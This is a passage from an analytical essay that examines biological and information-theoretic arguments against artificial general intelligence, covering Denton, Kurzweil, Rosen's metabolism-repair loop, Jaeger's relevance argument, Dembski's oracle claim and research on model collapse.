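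For example, in 1996 the biochemists Daniel Minor and Peter Kim designed a segment of 11 amino acids and put it in two different positions in a small protein. The segment coiled into a helix in one position and stretched out into a strand in the other, so no one could have worked out its shape from its sequence alone.

But ordinary chemical forces produce this dependence on the whole. In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded ribonuclease, a protein of 124 amino acids, and broke the four bonds that hold its shape in place. Each bond joins two of the eight amino acids that contain a reactive sulphur atom. The first of the eight can pair with any of seven others, the next free one with any of five, and the next with any of three, which leaves one last pair. That allows

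7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105

ways of pairing them, and only one is right. When the team let the bonds form while the chain was still loose, the protein recovered about 1 percent of its activity, roughly what chance would give. When they let the chain fold first, it recovered nearly all of it. They did this in a test tube, with no living cell to guide the folding.

Some simple machines also have parts whose shape depends on the whole. The limbs of a bow straighten when the archer takes off the string that holds them curved. Denton could rightly say that a protein is far more intricate than a bow, but that is a difference of degree.

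The protein also differs from Kant's tree because its segments shape one another but don't make one another. Other molecules in the cell join the amino acids into a chain. An isolated protein has the holism that Denton describes, yet it is neither alive nor intelligent. This kind of holism therefore isn't enough for intelligence, though intelligence might still require it.

### From replication to reflection

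Denton argues that if machines cannot even replicate themselves, as bacteria do, there is little reason to expect them to achieve conscious reflection.

Such reasoning works when the greater ability includes the lesser. For example, someone who cannot lift 20 kilograms cannot lift 50. But reflection doesn't include replication, the first ability on Denton's list. A bacterium can copy itself in twenty minutes but cannot reason, and most neurons in an adult brain can no longer divide.

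Machines are further counterexamples. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than almost anyone, though it cannot grow or heal. An airliner flies faster than any bird, though it cannot reproduce. Engineers worked out what multiplication and fast flight require, and built that without the rest of the organism.

Denton opens by conceding that if organisms are like machines, strong AI follows. This doesn't imply that strong AI is impossible if organisms are unlike machines, just as a number that isn't divisible by four can still be even, as six is. Denton still needs the premise that intelligence depends on the properties that machines lack.

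Denton may also have conceded too much. Searle accepts that neurons are biological machines but denies that running a program could make a computer understand anything. If Searle is right, organisms are a kind of machine, and strong AI in his sense is still false.

A defender of Denton could answer that multiplication and flight are narrow tasks, which engineers could specify in advance. An agent needs general intelligence when nobody has told it what the task is. Even Kurzweil said, in Edge, that a computer with the power of a brain but without its methods would be just "an extremely fast calculator".

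The defender could then use Kant's second condition to explain this flexibility. An organism has to keep making itself or it dies, so some things are good for it and others bad. A hungry animal has its own reason to look for food and to give up a method that isn't working. Nothing is good or bad for a calculator, and someone else has to decide which sums are worth doing. On this account, self-production gives an organism its goals, and having goals makes it adaptable. Replication and limb regrowth are only signs of self-production. Neurons don't divide, but they fit the account because they constantly replace their own proteins.

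This is a much better argument than the one from the lesser to the greater, but it still has a gap. A chess program finds inventive ways to win although it has nothing at stake. It pursues a goal that people gave it, and a defender of the argument has to show that goals of this kind cannot support competence across all tasks. Language models make that harder to show, because they help with a very wide range of tasks although they produce none of their own parts.

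Calculators and aircraft are counterexamples only to claims about performance. Denton asked about *conscious* reflection, and a calculator's ability to multiply is no evidence that it experiences anything. These counterexamples therefore don't refute the version of his argument about consciousness, but that version still needs a reason to think that experience depends on self-production.

### Kurzweil's reply

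In the 2005 reply reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, Kurzweil shares Denton's wonder at living things and agrees that biological design involves profound principles. But he rejects the claim that only biology can use them, and says some machines already do.

Kurzweil starts by placing organisms and machines on a single continuum, with no sharp line between holistic organisms and modular machines. Biologists can pick out units with their own functions even among molecules, and more easily among organs and brain regions. Researchers had already modelled several dozen brain regions separately, which would have been impossible if every part of the brain affected every other part. Not all machines are modular, either.

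Kurzweil's main examples come from his own work with evolutionary computation. An evolutionary program makes many small changes throughout a design and keeps those that improve the whole, rather than perfecting one component at a time. The results are often lopsided and hard to follow, and Kurzweil says Denton's description of proteins fits them well, including "the sheer chaos of the arrangement". He also cites neural networks as a method that produces designs without planning them part by part.

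Denton says that because the parts of an organic whole exist only within it, engineers would have to specify the whole at once instead of building it up from independent modules. Kurzweil calls this sound advice and says he and others routinely follow it. He accepts Denton's remark that organic forms are "genuinely emergent", meaning that they have properties their parts lack in isolation. But he attributes those properties to patterns, and sees no reason why only natural systems should have them.

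Finally, Kurzweil objects to concluding that machines will never do something because they haven't done it yet. Denton had pointed out that nobody could work out the folded shape of a protein with even 100 components. Kurzweil replied that scientists had only recently acquired the tools to try, and that IBM was building a supercomputer fast enough to simulate folding. When the two discussed the problem, Denton himself guessed that a solution was perhaps a decade away. Kurzweil adds that engineers can re-create what the brain does without folding proteins, since neural implants already work that way.

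He was right not to treat folding as a permanent barrier, although the solution used a different method. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network trained on known protein structures, predicted the shapes of most proteins accurately without simulating how they fold. Joshua Bongard and Michael Levin make a similar point about dated comparisons in the title of their paper "Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines", published in *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy* (2023).

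The rest of the reply works better against Denton's protein than against Kant's tree. The weights in a neural network resemble the segments of a protein, since training adjusts each weight in light of all the others, and a weight copied into a different network would be useless there. But the weights don't make or maintain one another. People run the training procedure, and afterwards the weights can be stored unchanged on a disk for years. An organism that stopped producing its parts for that long would usually be dead. Evolved antennas don't meet Kant's second condition either. Kurzweil shows that machines can be holistic in Denton's weaker sense, but not that any machine he describes produces itself. He would need to show that only if Denton could establish that intelligence depends on self-production.

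Kurzweil also lumps Dembski and Denton together as critics who think machines can only be modular. Dembski had already rejected that charge in 2002, citing Denton's account of protein folding as an example of emergence without tidy modules. He did deny that mind is an emergent property of a purely material system.

This rejoinder clears Dembski of the charge, but it also weakens Denton's case. If protein folding is an example of what a material system can do, the holism of proteins is not evidence of anything beyond matter. Denton's best example therefore did not support Dembski's 2002 argument. When Dembski adopted Denton's argument in 2024, he quoted the passages on replication, change of form and regeneration but left out the proteins and Kant.

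### Vitalism

Denton presents his view as a form of vitalism, the doctrine that living things have some force or principle that lifeless matter lacks. He wrote of a division between the "vital" and mechanical modes of being, but Dembski's quotation makes the vitalism slightly less obvious by replacing "vital" with "organismal" in square brackets.

Vitalism has a poor record, part of which Denton recounts himself. In the early nineteenth century, many chemists believed that only living things could make the compounds found in living bodies. In 1828 the chemist Friedrich Wöhler tried to make a salt called ammonium cyanate and got urea, a substance in urine. The two compounds contain the same atoms in different arrangements. This synthesis alone did not end vitalism, but chemists went on to make many more organic compounds. In 1897 Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from yeast, with no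 living cells in it, could turn sugar into alcohol.

Vitalists then relied more on the development of embryos. In 1891 the biologist Hans Driesch had shaken apart the two cells of an early sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a complete, smaller larva. He argued that no machine could do this, because half of a machine cannot become a whole one, and he credited a non-physical agent that he called entelechy. Denton makes much the same comparison with his jumbo jet. Biologists now explain Driesch's result without entelechy. Each cell carries a full set of genes, and chemical signals between cells help determine what each becomes.

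Kant's views give Driesch little support. Kant considered explaining organisms by adding a soul to matter, but objected that this made them no easier to understand. He did assume a distinctive kind of living matter. There was plenty of experimental evidence against that assumption by 2002, but none in Kant's time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Denton's view is more plausible if the whole organism has emergent powers that come from the arrangement of its matter. That was the position of the organicists, early twentieth-century biologists who rejected both vital forces and the comparison with machines. But if the right arrangement is enough, engineers might one day produce it. Denton can rule this out by returning to a vital force, or by finding a reason why such arrangements can arise only from other organisms. Every known cell has come from another cell, but the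 first cell must have been an exception unless life has always existed.

Denton could fairly object that the victories over vitalism concerned only parts of organisms. Making urea, a molecule of eight atoms, is nothing like making a cell, let alone a mind. The history doesn't prove that engineers will succeed with whole organisms, but it makes it risky to argue, as vitalists repeatedly did, that something can't be done without life because no one has done it that way yet.

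## The version of the argument from theoretical biology

Some biologists and philosophers defend the contrast between organisms and machines without appealing to a vital force or intelligent design. They accept evolution and agree that living things consist of ordinary matter and obey the laws of physics. In their view, life differs from everything else in how its processes depend on one another. Unlike Denton, they also try to explain why intelligence should need that arrangement.

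### A cell that makes itself

A single cell lives in water that contains sugar and a few salts. A thin, fatty membrane surrounds the cell and keeps its enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions, close together. Without the membrane, the enzymes would drift apart and the reactions would stop. The membrane in turn depends on the reactions, because it wears out and only they can make the fatty molecules that repair it.

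This is a simple form of organisational closure. The closure applies only to production. Matter and energy must keep flowing through the cell, or it would die. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a living system's continuous production of itself autopoiesis.

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist in the philosophy department of the University of Vienna, gives a fuller version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He describes three jobs that a cell has to do. It makes large molecules such as proteins. It maintains the internal conditions in which those molecules fold and fit together properly. It also moves substances in and out through its membrane, which keeps those conditions steady. Transport needs proteins that the cell has already made and folded, so each job depends on the other two.

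A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't make the wick. Jaeger says that organisms go further because they use energy to build constraints, which are structures that channel a process without being consumed by it. Enzymes and blood vessels are examples. A computer chip also channels a process, but running a program doesn't build the chip.

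### From self-making to general intelligence

Jaeger argues that AI will not become generally intelligent. His argument begins like the defence of Denton above, with the claim that an organism has a stake in making itself and that this stake gives it goals of its own. He adds that general intelligence requires such goals, because real problems are not already defined and an agent to which nothing matters has no basis for defining them.

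This addition is the hardest part to establish. Jaeger supports it with a distinction between small and large worlds, which he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world, with a definite starting position, aim and set of moves. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an agent first has to work out what the problem is. It can't do this by searching through everything that might be relevant, because it would first have to decide where to search, which is also a question of relevance.

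On this view, organisms escape the regress because their needs already make certain features of the world relevant. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) use a paramecium and a porpoise to illustrate how the relevant properties of water depend on the organism swimming in it. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. The stickiness hardly affects a porpoise, which instead has to deal with the flow of water around its body.

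Jaeger holds that programs exist only in small worlds, because people supply the format of their data and the measure of their success. He takes seven marks of general intelligence from a book by Herbert Roitblat. Jaeger thinks programs can handle reasoning, problem solving and learning, but not the other four: common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows.

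Part of this conclusion follows from the definition. If general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, a system with no goals of its own lacks it, however well it performs. But if AGI is judged by performance, it could work entirely on tasks that people choose. The conclusion then depends on Jaeger's further claim, which researchers can test, that a machine with nothing at stake cannot compete with people when a task is ambiguous or calls for common sense.

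Jaeger's example of the simplest organism also creates some difficulty for his argument. He says that even a bacterium solves the problem of relevance, because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. But no bacterium worked out which chemicals were relevant. The mechanisms evolved because bacteria that responded to the wrong chemicals left fewer descendants. Training shapes a neural network in a similar way, except that the criterion is accurate prediction or high ratings instead of survival. Jaeger would have to show that only selection for survival can produce a general sense of what is relevant.

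Human goals have also moved far from survival. People spend years on mathematical proofs, and some die for a cause. Jaeger mentions suicide as an exception that takes great effort because it goes against an innate instinct. He could say that all our other goals grew out of survival, but if so, the source of a goal does not limit what it can become, and the goals a developer gives a machine might also grow into something else.

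### Purposes of its own

Nicholson gives a more exact account of what it means for a goal to be a system's own, using an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. The pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant, which helps the machine work, and this is good for the machine's owner. An elephant's heart circulates blood, which is good for the elephant, and nobody else has to benefit. When farmers use animals for their own ends, Nicholson treats this as an additional function that people impose on the animals' activity.

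An obvious objection is that a homing torpedo corrects its course towards a target, much as a hunting animal does. Nicholson replies that very different causes can produce the same behaviour. In the eighteenth century the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that appeared to eat grain and digest it. After his death, investigators found that the droppings did not come from the grain but had been loaded before each show. Nicholson adds that a torpedo is still a torpedo when switched off, while an organism cannot be switched off without losing its structure.

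That last claim is too strong. Clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen, where their chemistry practically stops, and some have developed into healthy children decades later. Nicholson could reply, correctly, that an embryo must start making itself again to do anything. But then the contrast depends on what the embryo does when active.

Nicholson's evidence that the whole organism governs its parts is better. In the 1940s the biologist Gerhard Fankhauser produced newts with unusual numbers of chromosome sets. Extra sets make a newt's cells larger, but the newts stayed the same size. In cross-section, the wall of a kidney duct had five to eight cells in embryos with one set, three to five in normal embryos, which have two sets, and one to three in embryos with five sets, where the cells stretched to fit. The duct was about the same size and thickness in each case. An engine would not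 adjust itself in this way to bolts that were twice the usual size.

But Nicholson thinks such systems could also be artificial. If synthetic biologists made a cell from scratch and it then maintained itself, he says, it would have purposes of its own. His contrast therefore depends on how a system is organised and doesn't limit what engineers can make.

Nicholson also points out that intelligent design relies on the picture of life that he rejects. Michael Behe, a biochemist and leading advocate of intelligent design, argues that cells contain literal machines, and infers a designer from them. Nicholson accepts that a machine is evidence of a maker but denies that an organism is evidence of one. This is awkward for Dembski, who holds that organisms show signs of design and, since 2024, that they show no signs of being mechanisms. He could reply that an organism can contain machines without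 being one, but he would then have to explain why the machinery inside a brain doesn't do the thinking.

### Screwdrivers, engine blocks and coconuts

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that no algorithm can have general intelligence. Their argument concerns affordances, which are what an object or situation lets a particular agent do, given that agent's goals. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a paperweight or a tractor chassis, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. According to the paper, nobody can list all such uses in advance or deduce one from another. For example, you can't deduce that the block's corners can crack coconuts from the fact that it is heavy enough to hold down paper.

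An algorithm, by contrast, can work only with the objects, properties and operations that its designers have defined, either explicitly or through their choice of data. Roli and colleagues compare it to a child with plastic building bricks. The child can combine the bricks in an enormous number of ways, but their shapes determine what is possible. If the child also gets sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can specify the possibilities in advance. The paper argues that organisms are in this second position and that algorithms never are.

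The paper then imagines a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block to do it with. By moving around at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. It might also push the block to the left. It has no way of knowing that the first discovery is useful and the second is not. Roli and colleagues do allow that a program could find the solution if it had three pieces of information:

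- The block has hard, sharp corners.
- Hitting a breakable object against such a corner can break it.
- Coconuts are breakable.

This concession covers much of what language models do. People have written about the hardness of iron, the shells of nuts and thousands of similar things, and a model trained on that writing can combine what it has learned and apply it to a problem its developers never considered. Coconuts and engine blocks are no longer a fair test, because the paper has been online since 2022 and is probably in training data. A fair test would need objects and a problem that nobody has written about together.

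The inference from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them" is also invalid. Nobody can list all the sums either, but the rule for adding 1 to a binary number works for every number. An algorithm needs a way of producing answers, not a list of them. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and parts of words. The number of different sequences of 20 items is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴.

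Nearly all the texts of a given length that a fixed vocabulary can produce are nonsense, but they include every use of a screwdriver that anyone could describe in that length with those words. Roli and colleagues regard novelty of this kind as merely combinatorial. But an inventor who describes a new tool in English is also recombining old words, so a fixed vocabulary does not exclude any use that people can put into words. The difficulty is finding the sensible descriptions among the nonsense, and only experiments can show how well a machine does that.

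The paper anticipates an objection based on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It replies that a network finds correlations only among the variables in its data, and only by a measure of success that people chose. It adds that without a goal, any accidental regularity would be as meaningful as any other. This shows that a trained system gets its goal from people. But the robot in the example already has a goal. It doesn't know what breaks coconuts, and giving it a desire of its own to eat one would not teach it that.

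The argument is more persuasive about things nobody has written down, such as how a particular rusty lid gives way when someone leans on it. A machine would have to discover these by trying. Roli and colleagues think a robot's trials would depend on luck, because the early steps towards a solution often show no sign of progress. People and crows face the same difficulty when they improvise, and they rely on experience with similar objects. Roli and colleagues don't identify anything people or crows do when improvising that a robot with similar experience couldn't do.

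### Rosen's loop

Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist who died in 1998, tried to express the difference between organisms and machines mathematically. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) explains the puzzle he began with in the late 1950s. The working parts of a cell wear out, so something must repair them. Whatever repairs them also wears out and needs its own repairer. Either the series of repairers never ends, which is impossible in a finite cell, or the system as a whole repairs its own repairers.

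Rosen's solution was the metabolism-repair system, or (M,R)-system. It contains three processes:

- Metabolism turns food from outside into the cell's products.
- Repair turns some of those products into new metabolic machinery.
- Replication uses the metabolic machinery to make new repair machinery.

A fourth process to maintain replication would restart the regress. Rosen avoided this by letting the products of metabolism carry out replication. Metabolism then makes the products, the products make the repair machinery, and the repair machinery makes the metabolism. Only the food comes from outside. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) writes the loop as three equations:

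B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = β(f), with β = B.

Here A is the food, f is metabolism, B is its products, Φ is repair and β is replication. The last condition closes the loop. It also makes B both a product of metabolism and a function that acts on metabolism.

Rosen borrowed the term "efficient cause" from Aristotle for whatever carries out a change, such as a carpenter who makes a table out of wood. He described organisms as closed to efficient causation, meaning that an organism itself produces everything that carries out changes within it. *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* gives a chemical example, a hypothetical network that takes in three substances, S, T and U. A catalyst called STU helps S and T combine into ST. A second process uses U to make new STU, which replaces molecules lost to decay or diluted by growth.

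Rosen claimed that a Turing machine cannot fully simulate such a system. He called a function "simulable" if a Turing machine can take any input for which the function is defined and halt after finitely many steps with the right output, in a passage quoted in *Closing the Loop* (2024). He argued that no model with the closed loop could meet this standard, because each part of the loop is defined in terms of the others and ultimately in terms of itself.

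Rosen's argument allows that computers can imitate living things. Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, explain that his followers distinguish simulations from models. A simulation only has to behave roughly like the organism, while a model's causes must also depend on one another as they do in the organism. Roli and colleagues take Rosen to mean that every computer model leaves out some possible behaviour, and that a model extended to include that behaviour will still leave out something else. They compare this to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent and sufficiently powerful set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

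### Computable versions of the loop

In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's equations in the lambda calculus, a notation in which functions can take functions, including themselves, as inputs. They found functions that satisfy the equations. A Turing machine can compute whatever the lambda calculus can express, so this seemed to refute Rosen.

A simple program shows that circular definition alone doesn't make something non-computable. The program has three short functions. The first, metabolism, returns products when it receives food. The second, products, returns repair when it receives metabolism. The third, repair, returns metabolism when it receives products. All three of Rosen's equations hold, and each function finishes after one step. Functions in ordinary programming languages refer to one another like this all the time.

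Rosen's defenders have several replies. María Luz Cárdenas and colleagues objected that the 2009 version ignores the difference between all the products of metabolism and the few that act as catalysts. They also said that Rosen required every computation to halt. Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, has dismissed other computer versions as mere simulations. A defender could also say that the three short functions don't make one another, since the programmer wrote all of them. That is true, but it concerns physical manufacture and doesn't show that there is anything a Turing machine cannot compute.

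Gatherer and Galpin answer the point about halting. The standard theory requires a computation to halt only on inputs for which the function is defined, so if Rosen required more, he was using "computable" in an unusual sense, and his conclusion about life is much weaker. The passage in *Closing the Loop* suggests that he may not have, because it mentions only such inputs. In that case, his defenders still need to show that the functions in the loop are not computable in the standard sense.

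In the newest defence, *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) argue that if every computation must halt, the 2009 model becomes uncomputable, because checking that a self-referring network completes all its loops in finite time amounts to solving the halting problem. Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. But a particular program can still halt, and someone may be able to prove that it does. The three short functions plainly halt. A cell also doesn't have to check in advance that its loops will close. Rubin and colleagues describe life as a process that never halts, but many ordinary programs, such as operating systems, also run until someone stops them. They call their conclusions provisional and say they are not trying to settle whether Rosen's formal claims are right.

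They also follow Rosen in treating protein folding as a process that no algorithm fully captures. Their evidence is that AlphaFold's predictions depend on a database of known structures and do not perfectly match structures measured in the laboratory. An imperfect prediction is poor evidence of non-computability, since weather forecasts are imperfect too. Anfinsen's ribonuclease also folded in a test tube, so folding does not always need the closed loop of a living cell.

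*An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) accepts that a system could have Rosen's closed loop but argues that replication has to be an extra assumption, because it does not follow from the rest of the system as Rosen suggested. Organisms may well be closed to efficient causation, but this is then a hypothesis that biologists would have to support with evidence. *Integral Biomathics* reports that other critics found Rosen's central proof, that living systems are not mechanisms, to be wrong.

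Gatherer and Galpin also modelled the loop on a computer as three enzyme reactions. With a constant supply of 1,000 food molecules, the system settled at about 495 molecules of product, 577 of repair enzyme and 286 of metabolic enzyme. Under other settings, the equations for average behaviour predicted a steady state, but in one run with random fluctuations all the reactions stopped for good halfway through. Gatherer and Galpin don't claim to have refuted Rosen, because his followers could say that the program distorts the loop.

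Even if Rosen was right, his result would have little bearing on intelligence. It applies to bacteria as much as to people, so it doesn't identify anything that thinking requires. To match human ability, a machine only has to do cognitive tasks as well as people do, and a simulation that doesn't reproduce every possible behaviour of a human body might be good enough for that.

### Machines that no longer fit the contrast

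Joshua Bongard, a roboticist, and Michael Levin, a developmental biologist, think the whole debate relies on an outdated idea of machines. In their paper on twentieth-century machines, they argue that critics compare organisms with rigid, predictable devices, but that machines need not be either. Engineers now build systems that learn, change and surprise their makers. Bongard and Levin expect designed and evolved systems to become harder to tell apart, and want to revise words such as "machine", "robot" and "program" accordingly. They have helped make small moving bodies from frog cells, using shapes chosen by an evolutionary program.

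Their reply works against some of Nicholson's contrasts and not others:

| Question | Nicholson's organism | Nicholson's machine | A current AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts depend on the whole for their properties? | Yes | No | The weights do in their effects; the chips don't |
| Who maintains and repairs it? | The organism | Its maker or user | Mostly people, though software can work around some faults |
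| Does its material keep changing? | Yes | No | Only when people replace parts |
| Does it still exist when it stops working? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whose purposes does it serve? | Its own | Its maker's or user's | Its developers' and users' |

Only the first contrast has clearly weakened. An AI system that ran its own power stations and chip factories would challenge the others, and Bongard and Levin's reply does not depend on whether such a system is made of silicon or flesh. Until someone builds one, Nicholson's main distinction still describes existing machines.

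Defenders of the biological argument have also changed how they describe AI. In 2022 Roli and colleagues wrote that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, with no contribution from its own internal history. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objected that a language model has gigabytes of such history in its trained weights, and more in the text it is working on. Rubin and colleagues, including Roli, now accept something close to this. They note that models adapt within a conversation, some store memories between conversations, and agents act and respond to the results. They call these features engineered approximations of closure, because these feedback loops carry information but do not rebuild the hardware or training procedures that make them possible.

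In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) propose replacing the question of whether something is an agent with four conditions that researchers could test separately: whether a system regenerates its own working structures, acts in ways that keep it viable, anticipates what will happen and adjusts its behaviour, or rebuilds the standards by which it counts as viable. The conditions don't form a hierarchy, and they are meant to apply to artificial systems as well as living ones. López-Díaz and Gershenson think Nicholson's contrast is useful but cannot by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. They also warn that treating agency as a basic property of life, without explaining how simpler matter could acquire it, comes close to vitalism.

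### What the biological arguments establish

The arguments could support three conclusions, which people often confuse. The weakest is that machines are not alive. This is true of existing computers, since none of them makes the parts that keep it running. Kurzweil could accept this conclusion without giving up any of his claims about machines' abilities.

A stronger conclusion is that current AI has no goals of its own. This follows if a system's own goals are only those that arise from keeping itself in existence, because a model's weights last just as long on a disk whether or not the model succeeds at anything. But a system can pursue a goal that is not its own in this sense. A programming agent told to fix a bug can decide which files to read, form a theory about the cause and drop it when a test fails. Whether a system's goals are its own in this sense may matter more for consciousness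 than for intelligence, since some biological theories connect experience with the need to stay alive.

These arguments don't show that AGI is impossible, and neither Jaeger nor Roli and colleagues claim that it is. Jaeger predicts that if anyone creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues limit their claim to the current algorithmic approach and suggest that it might not apply to robots made from living cells. Such a robot would still be a machine in Kurzweil's sense, because people would have designed it. If it reached general intelligence, it would refute Dembski's view that AGI is unattainable, though it wouldn't vindicate Kurzweil's view that the material makes no difference.

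Dembski therefore cannot get the result he needs from these biologists. To rule out AGI on ordinary computers, a defender of the argument would have to name a cognitive task that a system can learn only if it has a stake in its own survival. Jaeger's candidates include common sense and ill-defined problems, and researchers can measure how well machines handle both.

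## Dembski's argument that machines cannot create information

Dembski also has an argument against AGI that doesn't depend on biology. It starts from the oracle, which in computer science is an outside source that supplies answers to an algorithm. Turing introduced oracles in 1938 to study what algorithms could do with help. Dembski gives the example of one that reveals tomorrow's price for a stock, which a simple program could use to get rich today. He then stretches the word to cover any source of information outside the machine, and argues that people are the oracles AI depends on.

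Dembski claims that even a finished AI system needs people to keep feeding it new information and would decay without them. He calls this the oracle problem. His claim goes further than the point everyone accepts, that people design language models and wrote most of the text the models learn from. He thinks a real AGI would have to leave us behind and learn by itself, so he calls the need for human help "the death knell for AGI".

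The definition of AGI doesn't require that much independence. A machine could match people at every cognitive task and still read the news and learn from people's discoveries, as every scientist does. But people also make discoveries, and a system that could only return what people had put into it would never match them. Dembski bases his view that AI is such a system on the geometry of neural networks, experiments in which models learned from their own output, and a law about probability.

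### Blends of old data

Dembski also argues from geometry that a neural network works in a space with a fixed, finite number of dimensions. He infers that everything it produces is a combination of what the space already contains, that these combinations drift towards an average, and that the network therefore can't produce anything fundamentally new.

Two numbers fix a point on a flat page, such as *u* = (2, 0) or *v* = (0, 2). A linear combination of *u* and *v* multiplies each by any number and adds the results, as in *u* + 3*v* = (2, 6). Every point on the page is a linear combination of *u* and *v*.

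A convex combination blends points using multipliers that can't be negative and must add up to 1. Half of *u* and half of *v* gives (1, 1), and a quarter of *u* with three quarters of *v* gives (0.5, 1.5). All blends of *u* and *v* lie on the straight line between them. If we add a third point, (0, 0), the blends fill a triangle, which is a simple example of a simplex. The point (2, 6) is in the same plane but outside the triangle.

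Dembski moves from linear combinations to convex ones in a single step, and his conclusion requires convex ones. Linear combinations of *u* and *v* can reach every point on the page. Even convex combinations don't have to drift towards the middle, because each corner of the triangle is itself a convex combination, with a multiplier of 1 for that corner and 0 for the others. Only repeated averaging would bring the output to the centre.

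Language models do use convex combinations, which are weighted averages whose weights are positive and add up to 1. In a step called attention, the model takes such an average of the lists of numbers that represent the words so far. Its final output, a probability for each possible next word, is also a point in a simplex. But a corner of that simplex represents certainty about a single word rather than an average of several.

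The model also applies nonlinear functions. A simple one replaces every negative number with zero. The points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lie on a straight line through (0, 0), as do all their linear combinations. The function turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are off that line and whose linear combinations cover the whole plane. A large network repeats such steps through dozens of layers, so its output can lie well outside the linear combinations of its inputs.

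Nor do new data usually lie among the blends of old data. Suppose we have 1,000 old points and one new one, and each point is a list of independent random numbers. In any one position on the list, the new number has a 2 in 1,001 chance of being larger or smaller than all the old ones. If the lists are 1,000 numbers long, the chance that this happens in at least one position is

1 − (1 − 2/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

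A blend of the old points stays within their range in every position, so at least 86 percent of new points are not blends. The numbers in real pictures are not independent, but Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun reported in 2021 that new pictures from standard collections are also almost never blends of the old ones. Networks classify many of these pictures correctly, so they must do more than blend their training examples.

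Dembski adds that creativity is always at right angles to what exists and so requires new dimensions. But every black-and-white photograph with a million pixels is a point in the same million-dimensional space, and a photographer with an original idea doesn't need extra pixels. Mathematicians likewise write new proofs with old symbols. A fixed vocabulary of 50,000 words and parts of words allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 items, including every proof that anyone could write with that vocabulary at that length. A machine still has to find the good ones, but a fixed number of dimensions doesn't prevent it from doing so.

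### Training on copies of copies

Experiments on model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that occurs when models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models, give Dembski better support. He quotes the abstract of *The Curse of Recursion*, which Ilia Shumailov and five colleagues posted in 2023. Nature published a revised version in 2024.

In their main language experiment, Shumailov's team further trained a small model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated as much text as the original set contained, and the team used that text to train the next model. They repeated this for several generations. The later models got worse at predicting real text, and their output became strange. Given the beginning of a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

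The main cause is sampling. Suppose a word makes up 1 percent of a text, and a model writes 100 words with the same frequencies. The chance that the rare word doesn't appear at all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and in that case the next model, trained on that output, won't learn or use it. Common words are much less likely to disappear, so each generation is likely to lose some of what was rare. Models also fit their training data imperfectly, and later models learn the resulting errors as if they were correct data.

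Collapse is a real effect that can happen when someone trains new models on the output of old ones, depending on how they do it. The 2023 abstract attributed the damage to the "use" of model-generated content, which the abstract in Nature narrowed to "indiscriminate use". A finished model doesn't collapse if people leave it alone, because its weights stay the same. Its knowledge of current events goes out of date, as a person's would on a desert island, but its grammar and arithmetic don't decay.

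In Shumailov's own experiments, models got only slightly worse when the team kept a random tenth of the original text in each round of training. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested a less artificial procedure, adding each model's output to all the existing data. They compared this with replacing all the data in each round with the latest model's output, as in Shumailov's main experiment. Language models trained on short stories got worse when the data was replaced but not when the new output was added to it. The team found the same pattern in models of images and molecules.

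They could also prove it for a simple statistical model. When each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large as after one. When the data accumulate, the error after *n* generations is larger than after one by a factor of

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*².

After ten generations this factor is about 1.5, and it never exceeds 1.65, however long the process goes on.

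This result matters because Dembski's claim is about *ongoing* human input, and he explicitly set aside the data people supply at the start. Gerstgrasser's models avoided collapse by keeping that initial data, without people adding to it. But the accumulated data only kept the models from getting much worse, and reaching AGI would require them to improve.

### Learning from a test

A model can improve on its own output if something separates the good from the bad. In 2024 Yunzhen Feng and colleagues trained networks to summarise news and to solve a problem in matrix algebra. Performance on both tasks fell when the networks learned from unfiltered generated answers. When a checker chose which answers to keep, the models didn't collapse, even though some of the checkers made mistakes.

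Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A checker that can only multiply could therefore guide a system towards answers that neither had at the start.

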